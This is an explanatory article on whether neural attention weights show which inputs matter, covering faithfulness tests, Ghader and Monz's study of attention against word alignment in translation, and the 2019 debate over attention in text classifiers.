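# Making attention weights show which inputs matter, without aiming for better performance

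## What attention weights are and how to test whether they show importance

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each input position a number, called an attention weight, and uses these weights to average the network's internal vectors. The weights are never negative and sum to one. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced the mechanism in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* because translation systems of the time encoded every source sentence as a single vector of fixed size and handled long sentences poorly. Attention let the system spread the information over as many vectors as there were words. It also produced a row of weights for each translated word, which could be drawn as a heat map over the source sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted these heat maps as showing which source positions mattered more.

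Other researchers applied that reading well beyond translation. If a classifier labels a film review negative and puts most of its weight on "dull", the weights look like an explanation. Whether they are one depends on input importance, meaning how much a given part of the input actually affects the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) disputed the reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, and Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, surveyed nearly thirty works in the debate. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and points out that the earlier studies mostly concerned models that classify text rather than generate it.

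Most research on attention tries to make models more accurate. A smaller line of work tries to make the weights more informative while keeping accuracy about the same, since a clear explanation of a much worse model is of little use to anyone who wanted the better one. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) counts a gain in transparency only if predictive performance stays comparable to that of an ordinary model. *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021) applies the same condition to translation, measuring performance with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100.

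### From words to a weighted average

The first part of the model is the encoder. It replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers learned for that word, and then computes one hidden state per position: the vector the network holds for that position after reading its surroundings. A recurrent encoder works through the sentence in order,

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding at position $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state. Many of the studies use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the past carries over. A bidirectional encoder adds a second pass from the end of the sentence and joins the two vectors, so that $h_t$ draws on the words to the right as well.

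A scoring function then compares each hidden state with a query $q$. In question answering the query is a vector for the question; in translation it is the current state of the decoder, the part that writes the output. Classifiers with a single input text often do without a separate query and use learned parameters alone. Two scoring functions are common:

$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W_1 h_t + W_2 q) \qquad \text{or} \qquad e_t = \frac{h_t^\top q}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

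The first is additive attention, with $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ learned in training. The second is the scaled dot product, with $m$ the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights give the context vector:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

An exponential is never zero, so the softmax gives every position a nonzero weight. (Sparse attention, covered later, replaces the softmax with a function that can return exact zeros.) A simple classifier predicts from $c$ alone, for instance $\hat y = \sigma(\theta^\top c)$, where $\theta$ holds learned parameters and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability.

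Take the three-word text "a dull film", with invented hidden states of two numbers each and invented scores.

| Position | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| dull | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| film | (1, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |

The context vector is 0.090 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (2, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 1) = (1.575, 0.335). With $\theta = (1, -1)$, the output layer computes 1.575 − 0.335 = 1.240, which $\sigma$ converts into a probability of 0.78 that the review is negative.

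A position's effect on the output depends on its attention weight, what its hidden state contains, and what the output layer does with that state. In this toy case, "film" gets a quarter of the attention but adds nothing to the sum, because its hidden state is (1, 1) and $\theta$ maps it to 1 − 1 = 0. "Dull" adds 1.330 and "a" subtracts 0.090.

Translation repeats the calculation for every output word, which gives a grid of weights with one row per translated word. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) describes the version that several later studies use. It tests a plain dot product $q^\top h_t$, a "general" form $q^\top W h_t$ with a learned matrix between the two vectors, and an additive form. The decoder then joins the context vector to its own hidden state to predict the next word. The simple classifier has no equivalent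 of this decoder state, which carries the translation so far. A word that is easy to guess from the preceding ones may therefore need little from the source sentence, whatever the attention weights are.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaces the recurrent network with self-attention, in which the positions of a text attend to one another. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value, and the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax gives each position its own set of weights over all positions. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, so it produces 48 square grids of weights for a single sentence.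 From the second layer on, the vectors being weighted already mix information from several words, and *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) describes this mixing as increasing from layer to layer. Each layer also adds its input back to its output, so some information bypasses the attention step.

### A weight on a position is not a weight on a word

A heat map shows the weights over the words, but in the context vector each weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies a hidden state $h_t$, which depends on the whole sentence. Bahdanau and colleagues described their hidden states as holding information about the entire input, with a strong focus on the parts around the corresponding word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the problem with attention in recurrent models arises because people present the weights as if they referred to the original input, when the model computes them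 from hidden states that any word may have influenced.

In the phrase "not a good film", a recurrent encoder's hidden state at "good" can record that "not" came earlier. The model could reasonably give that position a large weight, but the heat map would then show "good" as the reason for a negative label. An encoder can also carry a summary of the sentence to the last position, and a large weight there would highlight a full stop.

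Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, argue that training does not push each hidden state to stay close to its own word. A classifier's training objective rewards only the right label, so the encoder can discard any information the label does not require, and the gates of an LSTM tend to discard it. On their account, a weight at position $t$ concerns, at best, the input word in context.

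Attention weights bear directly on which hidden states shaped the prediction. Which words shaped those hidden states is a separate question. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) stress this distinction in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, since a short list of influential hidden states need not translate into a short list of influential words. Even for hidden states, the weights mean little if the states all point in nearly the same direction (which Mohankumar and colleagues measure as conicity), because any set of weights then produces nearly the same average. Much of the later work tries to address one of these two problems.

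### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from conflating two senses of "explanation", which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the program may be the worst possible outcome. For attention, Mohankumar and colleagues make faithfulness easier to test by requiring that a higher weight imply a greater impact on the prediction.

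Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no measurement of faithfulness should rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether the explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with gold labels, the answers that people supplied, because a model can be wrong, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show the bad reason behind it. Moradi and colleagues apply this to translation, concluding that researchers should not score the faithfulness of attention by comparing it with word alignments, which record the source words that each translated word corresponds to.

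The measure should also allow for degrees of faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where it doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think collecting such counterexamples achieves little. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs.

They are equally wary of assuming that a model is "inherently interpretable" without testing it, and of concluding that an explanation shows how a model works because people perform better with it. If a system highlighted random content words when its answer was right and random punctuation when its answer was wrong, its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

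Some researchers, such as Tutek and Šnajder, do not follow these rules. They define a faithful set of weights using an imagined oracle that sorts words into relevant and irrelevant, and they let a human reader decide which words are relevant. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this defines plausibility rather than faithfulness. So a finding that attention moved from commas to adjectives is evidence only about plausibility until somebody intervenes on the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that inspecting a transformer's weights without intervening cannot establish what caused an output.

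Researchers have not yet settled on a formal definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most work relies on either the informal sense or particular tests, and proposes checkable conditions instead. One condition, agreement, requires an explanation's scores to predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance.

### The tests and the measures

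Most tests change something and record how far the output moves, which calls for a distance. For two predictions over the same labels, the usual choice is total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1, \hat y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\hat y_{1i} - \hat y_{2i}|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. To compare two sets of attention weights, researchers mostly use the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

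$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar\alpha),$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two sets and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i / r_i)$. It is 0 for identical weights and cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Some studies also apply it to predictions.

Gradient importance and leave-one-out assess the words themselves, without consulting the attention weights. Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes with a small change to one word's embedding. Meister and colleagues take the length of that gradient and divide by the total over all words, so that the values sum to one, as attention weights do:

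$$g_t = \frac{\lVert \partial \hat y / \partial x_t \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial \hat y / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

Jain and Wallace use a closely related measure but hold the attention weights fixed while computing it, so their gradient leaves out any effect a word has by shifting the attention. Leave-one-out is cruder and easier to picture. It deletes the word, reruns the whole model, and measures the total variation distance between the new prediction and the old one. Deleting the word changes the encoder's input, so every hidden state can change.

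The erasure test intervenes further inside the model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, leave the encoder alone, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and rerun only the final classification layer. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, outside the range the classification layer was trained on. In the toy example, erasing "dull" leaves weights of 0.269 on "a" and 0.731 on "film", and lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.78 to 0.43, which flips the decision. In the longer form of the test, Serrano and Smith erase positions from the highest weight downwards until the decision flips, then check whether another ranking flips it with fewer erasures. They acknowledge that this is the lowest standard attention might have to meet, since it concerns hidden states and ignores how the encoder made them.

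Other researchers erase words from the input instead. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds up when only those words remain. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses both on self-attention in transformers. But all erasure methods treat the contributions of different parts of the input as independent, a weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. If two sentences of a text are each enough to show that it is about sport, removing either one changes nothing, and someone reading the test naively would conclude that both are unimportant.

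In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffle the attention weights among a text's tokens 100 times, holding the hidden states fixed, and take the median total variation distance from the original prediction. One shuffle of the toy example gives 0.665 to "a", 0.245 to "dull" and 0.090 to "film". The probability falls to 0.46, a total variation distance of 0.32, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.19. A small change in the output after a large change in the weights would suggest that the original weights had little to do with the prediction.

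Shuffling is one way to make counterfactual attention, a substitute set of weights used to test whether the prediction changes. Researchers can also search for the weights that differ most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance. Some substitutes are bound to exist. For example, weights of about 0.25 on "a", 0.75 on "dull" and zero on "film" give the same 0.78 as before. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove this more generally for a transformer head. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors that span at most as many dimensions as the head has, often 64. When the text is more than one position longer than that number, there are in general infinitely many valid sets of weights that give exactly the same output. The existence of an alternative is therefore weak evidence, and it matters more how far the alternative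 is from the original and how the researcher found it.

Correlation measures how closely attention weights agree with gradient importance or leave-one-out scores. Kendall's τ compares only their order. It is the number of pairs of positions that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close their relationship is to a straight line, with positive values when they rise together. Both coefficients range from −1 to 1.

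The choice between Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ can determine whether attention appears to match other measures of importance. Suppose that gradient importance in the toy example is 0.20 for "a", 0.65 for "dull" and 0.15 for "film". Attention and gradients both rank "dull" well above the other two words, and differ only in which of those two comes last. Pearson correlation is 0.94, but Kendall's τ is 0.33 because one pair in three is out of order. In a text of several hundred words, nearly all the pairs involve words that hardly matter, so Mohankumar and colleagues prefer Pearson correlation. Jain and Wallace, who used Kendall's τ, acknowledge this problem. They also concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that how strong a correlation should be before anyone trusts the weights is subjective.

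## Ghader and Monz: comparing attention with word alignment in translation

The statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones depended on word alignments, which link the words of a sentence to the corresponding words of its translation. Tools such as GIZA++ computed these alignments from a large collection of translated sentences. Attention weights in a neural system can be laid out in much the same kind of grid as an alignment, so in 2016 several groups tried to improve the weights by training them on alignments.

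They had reason to think it needed improving. In *Neural Machine Translation with Supervised Attention*, Liu, Utiyama and colleagues (2016) measured the alignment error rate of a Chinese-to-English system's attention. It was 50.6%, compared with 30.6% for GIZA++ (lower is better). Their explanation was that GIZA++ can use both complete sentences, whereas a neural system computes its attention weights before it knows the next word of the translation.

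Their remedy was to run GIZA++ over the training data and penalise the network whenever its weights differed from the result:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\Delta(\alpha, \hat\alpha).$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y$ its translation, $\hat\alpha$ the GIZA++ alignment rewritten as weights, and $\Delta$ a measure of disagreement. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 0.3 for their main experiment, controls how much the disagreement counts. The alignment error rate fell to 43.3%, and BLEU rose by an average of 2.2 points on news text. On a travel corpus with only 30,000 training pairs, BLEU rose from 35.9 to 40.7.

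Chen, Matusov and colleagues (2016) used a very similar penalty in *Guided Alignment Training for Topic-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, with uneven results. On eBay product titles, BLEU rose from 18.6 to between 20.2 and 20.9, depending on the settings. On TED talks it rose only from 23.4 to 23.8, and the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation increased slightly.

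In *Supervised Attentions for Neural Machine Translation*, Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016) trained alignment and translation together, which raised BLEU on one Chinese-to-English test set from 35.59 to as much as 36.95. When they instead trained the alignment part first, froze it, and then trained only the output network, BLEU fell to 28.59, even though the attention matched hand-made alignments slightly better than the baseline's did. But the frozen part included the encoder, so the drop may be due less to the attention weights than to hidden states that suited alignment but not translation.

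Alkhouli, Bretschner and colleagues (2016), a fourth group often listed with these, replaced attention with two separate networks rather than training it. In their paper, *Alignment-Based Neural Machine Translation*, one network predicts the jump from one source position to the next, and the other predicts the translated word from a window around that position. Their best system beat an attention-based one by 0.9 and 0.2 BLEU on two German-to-English test sets. On two Chinese-to-English sets, it lost by 0.1 and won by 0.4. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) credits a later paper, by Alkhouli and Ney (2017), with supervising attention.

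Training attention on alignments helped a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. The translation company SYSTRAN reimplemented the penalty from Chen and colleagues, and *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016) describes it as conflicting with what attention learns by itself. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) examined what attention does learn. They asked whether it is a mistake for attention to depart from the alignment, or whether the system is using something the alignment leaves out.

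### The two systems and the measures

Ghader and Monz trained two German-to-English LSTM systems on 4.2 million sentence pairs. Both had four recurrent layers and a vocabulary of the 30,000 most common words in each language. They kept words whole instead of splitting rare ones into pieces so they could sort the results by part of speech.

The systems differ in what the decoder receives at each step. In the non-recurrent system, the decoder state $s_t$ depends on its own previous state and the last translated word. The attention score for source position $i$ is the dot product $h_i^\top s_t$. The input-feeding system computes the score in the same way, but also gives the decoder the vector $\tilde h_{t-1}$, which combined the context vector and the decoder state at the previous step:

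$$s_t = f(s_{t-1},\, y_{t-1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_t = f(s_{t-1},\, [\tilde h_{t-1};\, y_{t-1}]).$$

The second decoder therefore has some record of which parts of the source it has already used. Both designs come from Luong and colleagues.

For comparison, Ghader and Monz used 508 sentence pairs that people at RWTH Aachen University had aligned by hand. These contain 10,534 links between words, 91% of them marked "sure" and the rest "possible". Alignment error rate treats the two kinds differently. If $A$ is the set of links a system produces, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together, then

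$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

To get links out of attention, they took the most heavily weighted German word for each English word. That ignores everything except the largest weight, so they also defined a measure that uses the whole distribution. It starts by turning the hand-made links into weights, which they call a soft alignment. If $A_t$ is the set of source positions aligned to target word $t$, each of them gets an equal share:

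$$\mathrm{Al}_{t,i} = \begin{cases} 1/|A_t| & \text{if } i \in A_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A target word with no link counts as aligned to every source word. The attention loss is then the cross-entropy between the soft alignment and the attention weights, and the attention entropy measures how widely the weights are spread, whatever the alignment is:

$$L_t = -\sum_i \mathrm{Al}_{t,i} \log \alpha_{t,i}, \qquad E_t = -\sum_i \alpha_{t,i} \log \alpha_{t,i}.$$

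Finally, the word prediction loss is $-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $y_t$ is the correct next word and $y_{<t}$ are the words before it in the reference translation. The loss is low when the system gives the correct word a high probability.

For example, the German sentence "sie kommt morgen an" means "she arrives tomorrow". German splits the verb "ankommen" in two here, so "arrives" aligns to both "kommt" and "an". The attention weights below are invented.

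| German word | Soft alignment for "arrives" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| sie | 0 | 0.15 |
| kommt | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| morgen | 0 | 0.20 |
| an | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With natural logarithms, the attention loss is −0.5 ln 0.40 − 0.5 ln 0.25 = 1.15, and the entropy is 1.32, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four words. If "tomorrow" had an attention weight of 0.80 on "morgen", its attention loss would be only 0.22.

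Target words with several aligned source words, or none, look worse on the attention loss even when attention matches the alignment exactly. Perfect attention for "arrives", with 0.5 on each half of the verb, would still give a loss of 0.69. In this sentence, the loss for a word with no counterpart could never be below 1.39.

### Better alignment came with better translation

| | Non-recurrent | Input-feeding | GIZA++ |
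|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment error rate | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attention loss | 0.46 | 0.25 | – |
| BLEU, 2014 news test | 17.80 | 19.93 | – |
| BLEU, 2015 news test | 18.89 | 21.41 | – |
| BLEU, 2016 news test | 22.25 | 25.83 | – |
| BLEU, hand-aligned sentences | 23.85 | 27.18 | – |

The input-feeding system translates better on all four test sets, and its attention is much closer to the human alignments. The comparison covers only two systems, and the extra input could have improved translation and alignment independently.

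The attention losses are useful only for comparing the two systems. Ghader and Monz also report that attention puts an average of 54% of its weight on aligned words. If the losses use natural logarithms, that implies an average loss of at least −ln 0.54, or 0.62, but both losses they report are lower.

The error rate of 0.60 also looks oddly high next to the 0.34 to 0.39 that Luong and colleagues had reported on the same 508 sentences, though they were translating from English into German. Part of the gap might come from how the attention weights were assigned to words. When the scores depended on the content of the hidden states, Luong and colleagues assigned the weights from each step to the word that had just entered the decoder, while the formulas in Ghader and Monz assign them to the word the decoder is about to produce.

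Attention can agree poorly with word alignment because its weights are shifted by one position. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with automatic alignments in six language directions. In five of them, attention put between 60% and 65% of its weight on the aligned words. For German to English the figure was 16%, because the weights were off by one position. Koehn and Knowles could not explain the shift, and the translations were still good. Ghader (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Phrase-based and Neural Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis with a fuller version of Ghader and Monz's 2017 study, reports no such shift in the systems described here.

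GIZA++ no longer has the lowest error rate. *End-to-End Neural Word Alignment Outperforms GIZA++* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2020) reports a German-English error rate of 16.0%, against 18.9% for GIZA++ on the same test. Its best model has access to the whole translation, including later words. That fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that attention in an ordinary translation system is at a disadvantage because the system computes it before producing the word to be aligned.

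### Nouns follow the alignment and verbs do not

Sorting the English words by part of speech gives more interesting results. The losses and correlations below are for the input-feeding system.

| Word being generated | Attention on aligned words | Attention on other words |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 73% | 27% |
| Noun | 68% | 32% |
| Adjective | 66% | 34% |
| Punctuation | 55% | 45% |
| Adverb | 50% | 50% |
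| Conjunction | 50% | 50% |
| Verb | 49% | 51% |
| Adposition ("in", "of") | 47% | 53% |
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 45% | 55% |
| Pronoun | 45% | 55% |
| Particle ("'s", "off") | 36% | 64% |
| All words | 54% | 46% |

Ghader and Monz write that aligned words get less than half of the attention for most word classes, but in their figures this is true of only five of the eleven, with adverbs and conjunctions at exactly half. Even so, attention mostly follows the alignment for numerals, nouns and adjectives, and mostly departs from it for small grammatical words.

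The average attention loss for verbs is almost twice that for nouns, but verbs have a lower average word prediction loss. This suggests that attention to unaligned words is not simply a mistake, since that should make verbs harder to predict.

Ghader and Monz then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between attention loss and word prediction loss within each class. This is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks instead of values. A high correlation means that words with badly aligned attention tend to be the ones the system predicts badly. The correlation was relatively high for nouns and low for verbs.

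Attention entropy, which measures how widely the weights spread, showed a similar pattern. Attention is concentrated when the system generates a noun, and for nouns the entropy correlates closely with the attention loss. Attention is more spread out for verbs, although people aligned verbs to only 1.2 source words on average, against 1.1 for nouns. This spread has little to do with how well the system predicts the verb. Pronouns and particles also have widely spread attention and fairly low prediction loss.

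Ghader and Monz ran a grammatical parser over the German sentences to find out where the attention outside the aligned words went. For verbs, 16% of this attention fell on adverbial elements, which include negation, 14% on punctuation, and 9% each on auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. For nouns, 16% fell on punctuation, 12% on the complements of prepositions, and 10% each on adjectives and determiners. For conjunctions, 28% fell on punctuation.

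These percentages are shares of the attention that falls outside the aligned words. For verbs, that is only 51% of the total, so auxiliaries, subjects and objects together receive about 14% of all attention. Ghader and Monz also do not report how common each role is in the sentences, and some roles would get a sizeable share of the attention even if the weights were random.

It makes sense for a translation system to use subjects and auxiliaries when it produces a verb, since English verbs change with both. Koehn and Knowles had suggested that attention might reach a verb's subject and object because these help determine its meaning. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues gave the simpler example of translating "the man" into French, where a system has to know the word after "the" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". A strict alignment links "the" only to "l'" and leaves out "man", which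 determines that choice.

Punctuation is harder to explain this way. Both systems read the German sentence only from left to right, so some of this weight may fall on a summary of the sentence held at the final full stop.

The thesis also analyses the cases, nearly half of the total, where the most heavily weighted word was not an aligned one. When the system was generating a verb, that word was a noun 31% of the time, a pronoun 17% and an adverb 13%. Ghader thinks the nouns and pronouns were most likely the verb's subjects and objects. When the system was generating a noun, the misplaced weight was spread almost evenly across word classes, which Ghader interprets as a sign that attention had not properly learned where to focus. The difference is suggestive, but nouns ranked first for almost every class of generated word, and Ghader acknowledges that this may only be because nouns are so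 common.

### How this would explain the results of 2016

Ghader and Monz conclude that training attention on word alignments should help with nouns but may hurt with verbs. The system can translate a noun mostly from its aligned word, but a verb's form also depends on auxiliaries, subjects and negation. The training penalty would push attention weight away from those words, and the model would, as they put it, "forget these useful information". Text with many nouns should therefore benefit more from the training than ordinary prose.

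The results from Chen and colleagues fit this well. The gain was about two BLEU points on product titles, which consist largely of names, numbers and product features, and 0.4 on TED talks, which are ordinary speech with plenty of verbs.

The larger gain on product titles could also have come from copying. Chen and colleagues replaced numbers and product specifications with placeholders, and their system used the attention weights to decide which source item to copy back into each placeholder. It copied unknown words in the same way. Better-aligned attention would improve this copying directly, even if it did nothing for the words the network predicts itself, and product titles had many more placeholders and unknown words than TED talks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the network can learn the alignments in TED talks more easily by itself.

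The results from Liu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this. They gained 2.2 BLEU on news text, which contains many verbs, and nearly five points on travel phrases. If supervised attention makes the translation of verbs worse, the harm must have been small compared with the other improvements. Supervised attention may mainly help systems that have too little data to learn good attention, and Liu and colleagues did get their biggest improvement on their smallest corpus.

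None of the 2016 papers broke its gains down by part of speech, and Ghader and Monz did not train a supervised system of their own. A direct test would apply the alignment penalty only when the next word is a noun, then only when it is a verb, and compare the two. Until then, the explanation is a reasonable hypothesis that fits one of the results it was meant to cover better than the others.

Later work on transformers avoids the conflict to some extent. According to the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), Garg and colleagues applied a guided attention loss to a single head, with GIZA++ alignments as the target, and brought the alignment error rate to 16.0%. The other heads can still gather context, whereas a recurrent system with a single set of weights per word has to use the same weights for both purposes.

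### Whether verbs need the other words

Ghader and Monz take the low correlation for verbs as confirmation that the system has to use more than the aligned word to translate a verb. Their evidence does not establish this, because they measured how the attention weights were distributed and how well the system performed, but never changed the weights to test the effect.

Attention loss and prediction loss would have a low correlation if the system needed the subject and the auxiliary, but also if the attention for verbs hardly mattered. After "she has been", for example, the decoder can narrow down the next word from its own state, without much help from the German. This is even easier when word prediction loss is measured, because the system always gets the correct preceding words from the reference translation.

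Two factors unrelated to attention may also help explain why verbs are easier to predict than nouns. The English part-of-speech tags put auxiliaries and main verbs in one class, as Ghader notes when discussing a mismatch with the German tags. Auxiliaries such as "is", "has" and "will" are very common and often easy to guess, so they may lower the average loss for verbs. The 30,000-word vocabulary also probably raises the loss for nouns more than for verbs, because so many nouns are rare names and compounds.

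Ghader and Monz consider whether spread-out attention means the system cannot determine where to focus. They prefer the view that the spread is useful, and they cite the low prediction loss for pronouns and particles as support. But if the decoder can predict a pronoun from the preceding words, the loss will be low whether or not the attention weights are useful.

The thesis also mentions a contrary result. Tang and colleagues (2018) found that attention concentrated on nouns with more than one meaning even more than it did on other words. They had expected it to spread to the context words that would settle which meaning was right. The result would make sense if the encoder had already included the context in the noun's hidden state, because the model could then use that context without attending to words other than the aligned one.

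The difference between weights on positions and weights on words matters here too. For verbs, the 9% of the spare attention that goes to subjects falls on the hidden states at those positions, whatever they contain. Ghader acknowledges that reading attention as a choice between source words assumes each hidden state stands for its own word, and examines that assumption in a later chapter of the thesis. Ghader finds that the hidden states capture grammar and word meaning but also position, so much so that a word's nearest neighbours can include words that resemble it in neither grammar nor meaning.

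A proper test would intervene on the weights. For example, it could remove the weight from the subject and auxiliary while the system generates a verb, then check whether the system still gets the verb right. Moradi and colleagues later ran interventions on translation systems, using counterfactual attention.

### Agreement with people is not faithfulness

Even perfect agreement with the hand-made alignments would not have shown that attention explains the translation. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, alignment error rate can at most measure plausibility. Ghader and Monz did not claim otherwise. They wanted to know how attention differs from alignment, and they did not use the word "faithfulness". It is a mistake to treat the error rate, whether low or high, as proof of whether a heat map can be trusted.

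In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) found that a Transformer decoder's attention to the source sentence makes systematic alignment errors, because much of the weight goes to uninformative source tokens. They argue that this weight regulates how much the prediction draws on the source and how much on the translation so far. On their account, attention that aligns words badly still largely explains what the model predicts. If something similar happens in recurrent systems, the weight that Ghader and Monz found on punctuation might have little to do with the content of the sentence.

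The 2017 percentages also do not carry over to the language models that now do much translation. In an LSTM system, the attention weights over the source sentence sum to one, whereas a decoder-only language model divides each head's attention among the instructions, the source and its own output, which it reads as one text. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a speech translation system built on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Its developers scored every head by how often its most heavily weighted source token was the aligned one, and kept the best eight for each language pair. In a diagnostic test on 78 examples, 81% of the attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source text, and 17% to the source.

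*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that some attention heads concentrate on source words, others spread their weight evenly over the input, and others put sharp peaks on cues such as the word "English" or a colon. Averaging over all the heads would mix these patterns together, so a comparison with word alignments has to begin by choosing heads. But choosing them by how well they match the alignments partly determines the result in advance.

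## The 2019 dispute over attention in text classifiers

Ghader and Monz measured where a translation system's attention weights fell, but didn't change the weights to see how the output would respond. In 2019 two groups independently ran that test on text classifiers, where the output is a single label and changes in it are easy to measure. Both concluded that attention was an unreliable guide to what drove a prediction. Later that year a third group objected that one of them had changed the weights unfairly. All three worked mainly with recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced, but much of the later work on informative attention starts from their results.

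### Correlation with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of input importance, and replacing them with very different weights should change the output. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). The classification texts ranged from single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset, 19 tokens on average) to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens.

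Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM). For contrast, they also trained an averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding through one learned layer separately, so no hidden state contains information about neighbouring words. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each measure of importance.

| Dataset and class | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
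|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDb film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball (against hockey) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| AG News, world (against business) | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI inference, neutral | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

With the BiLSTM, attention agrees only modestly at best with gradients and leave-one-out scores, and hardly at all for posts about baseball. These two measures agree with each other considerably better than either does with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace use this to answer the objection that Kendall's τ is noisy in long texts. They argue that if irrelevant words were only adding noise, the noise should have lowered all of these correlations equally.

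The averaging encoder does much better, partly for a simple mathematical reason. With the attention weights held fixed, and each hidden state depending only on its own word, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta^\top c)\;\alpha_t\;\theta^\top \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},$$

so the attention weight $\alpha_t$ is itself a factor in the importance score. In a BiLSTM every hidden state can depend on word $t$, and the gradient becomes a sum over all positions:

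$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(\theta^\top c)\,\sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta^\top \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

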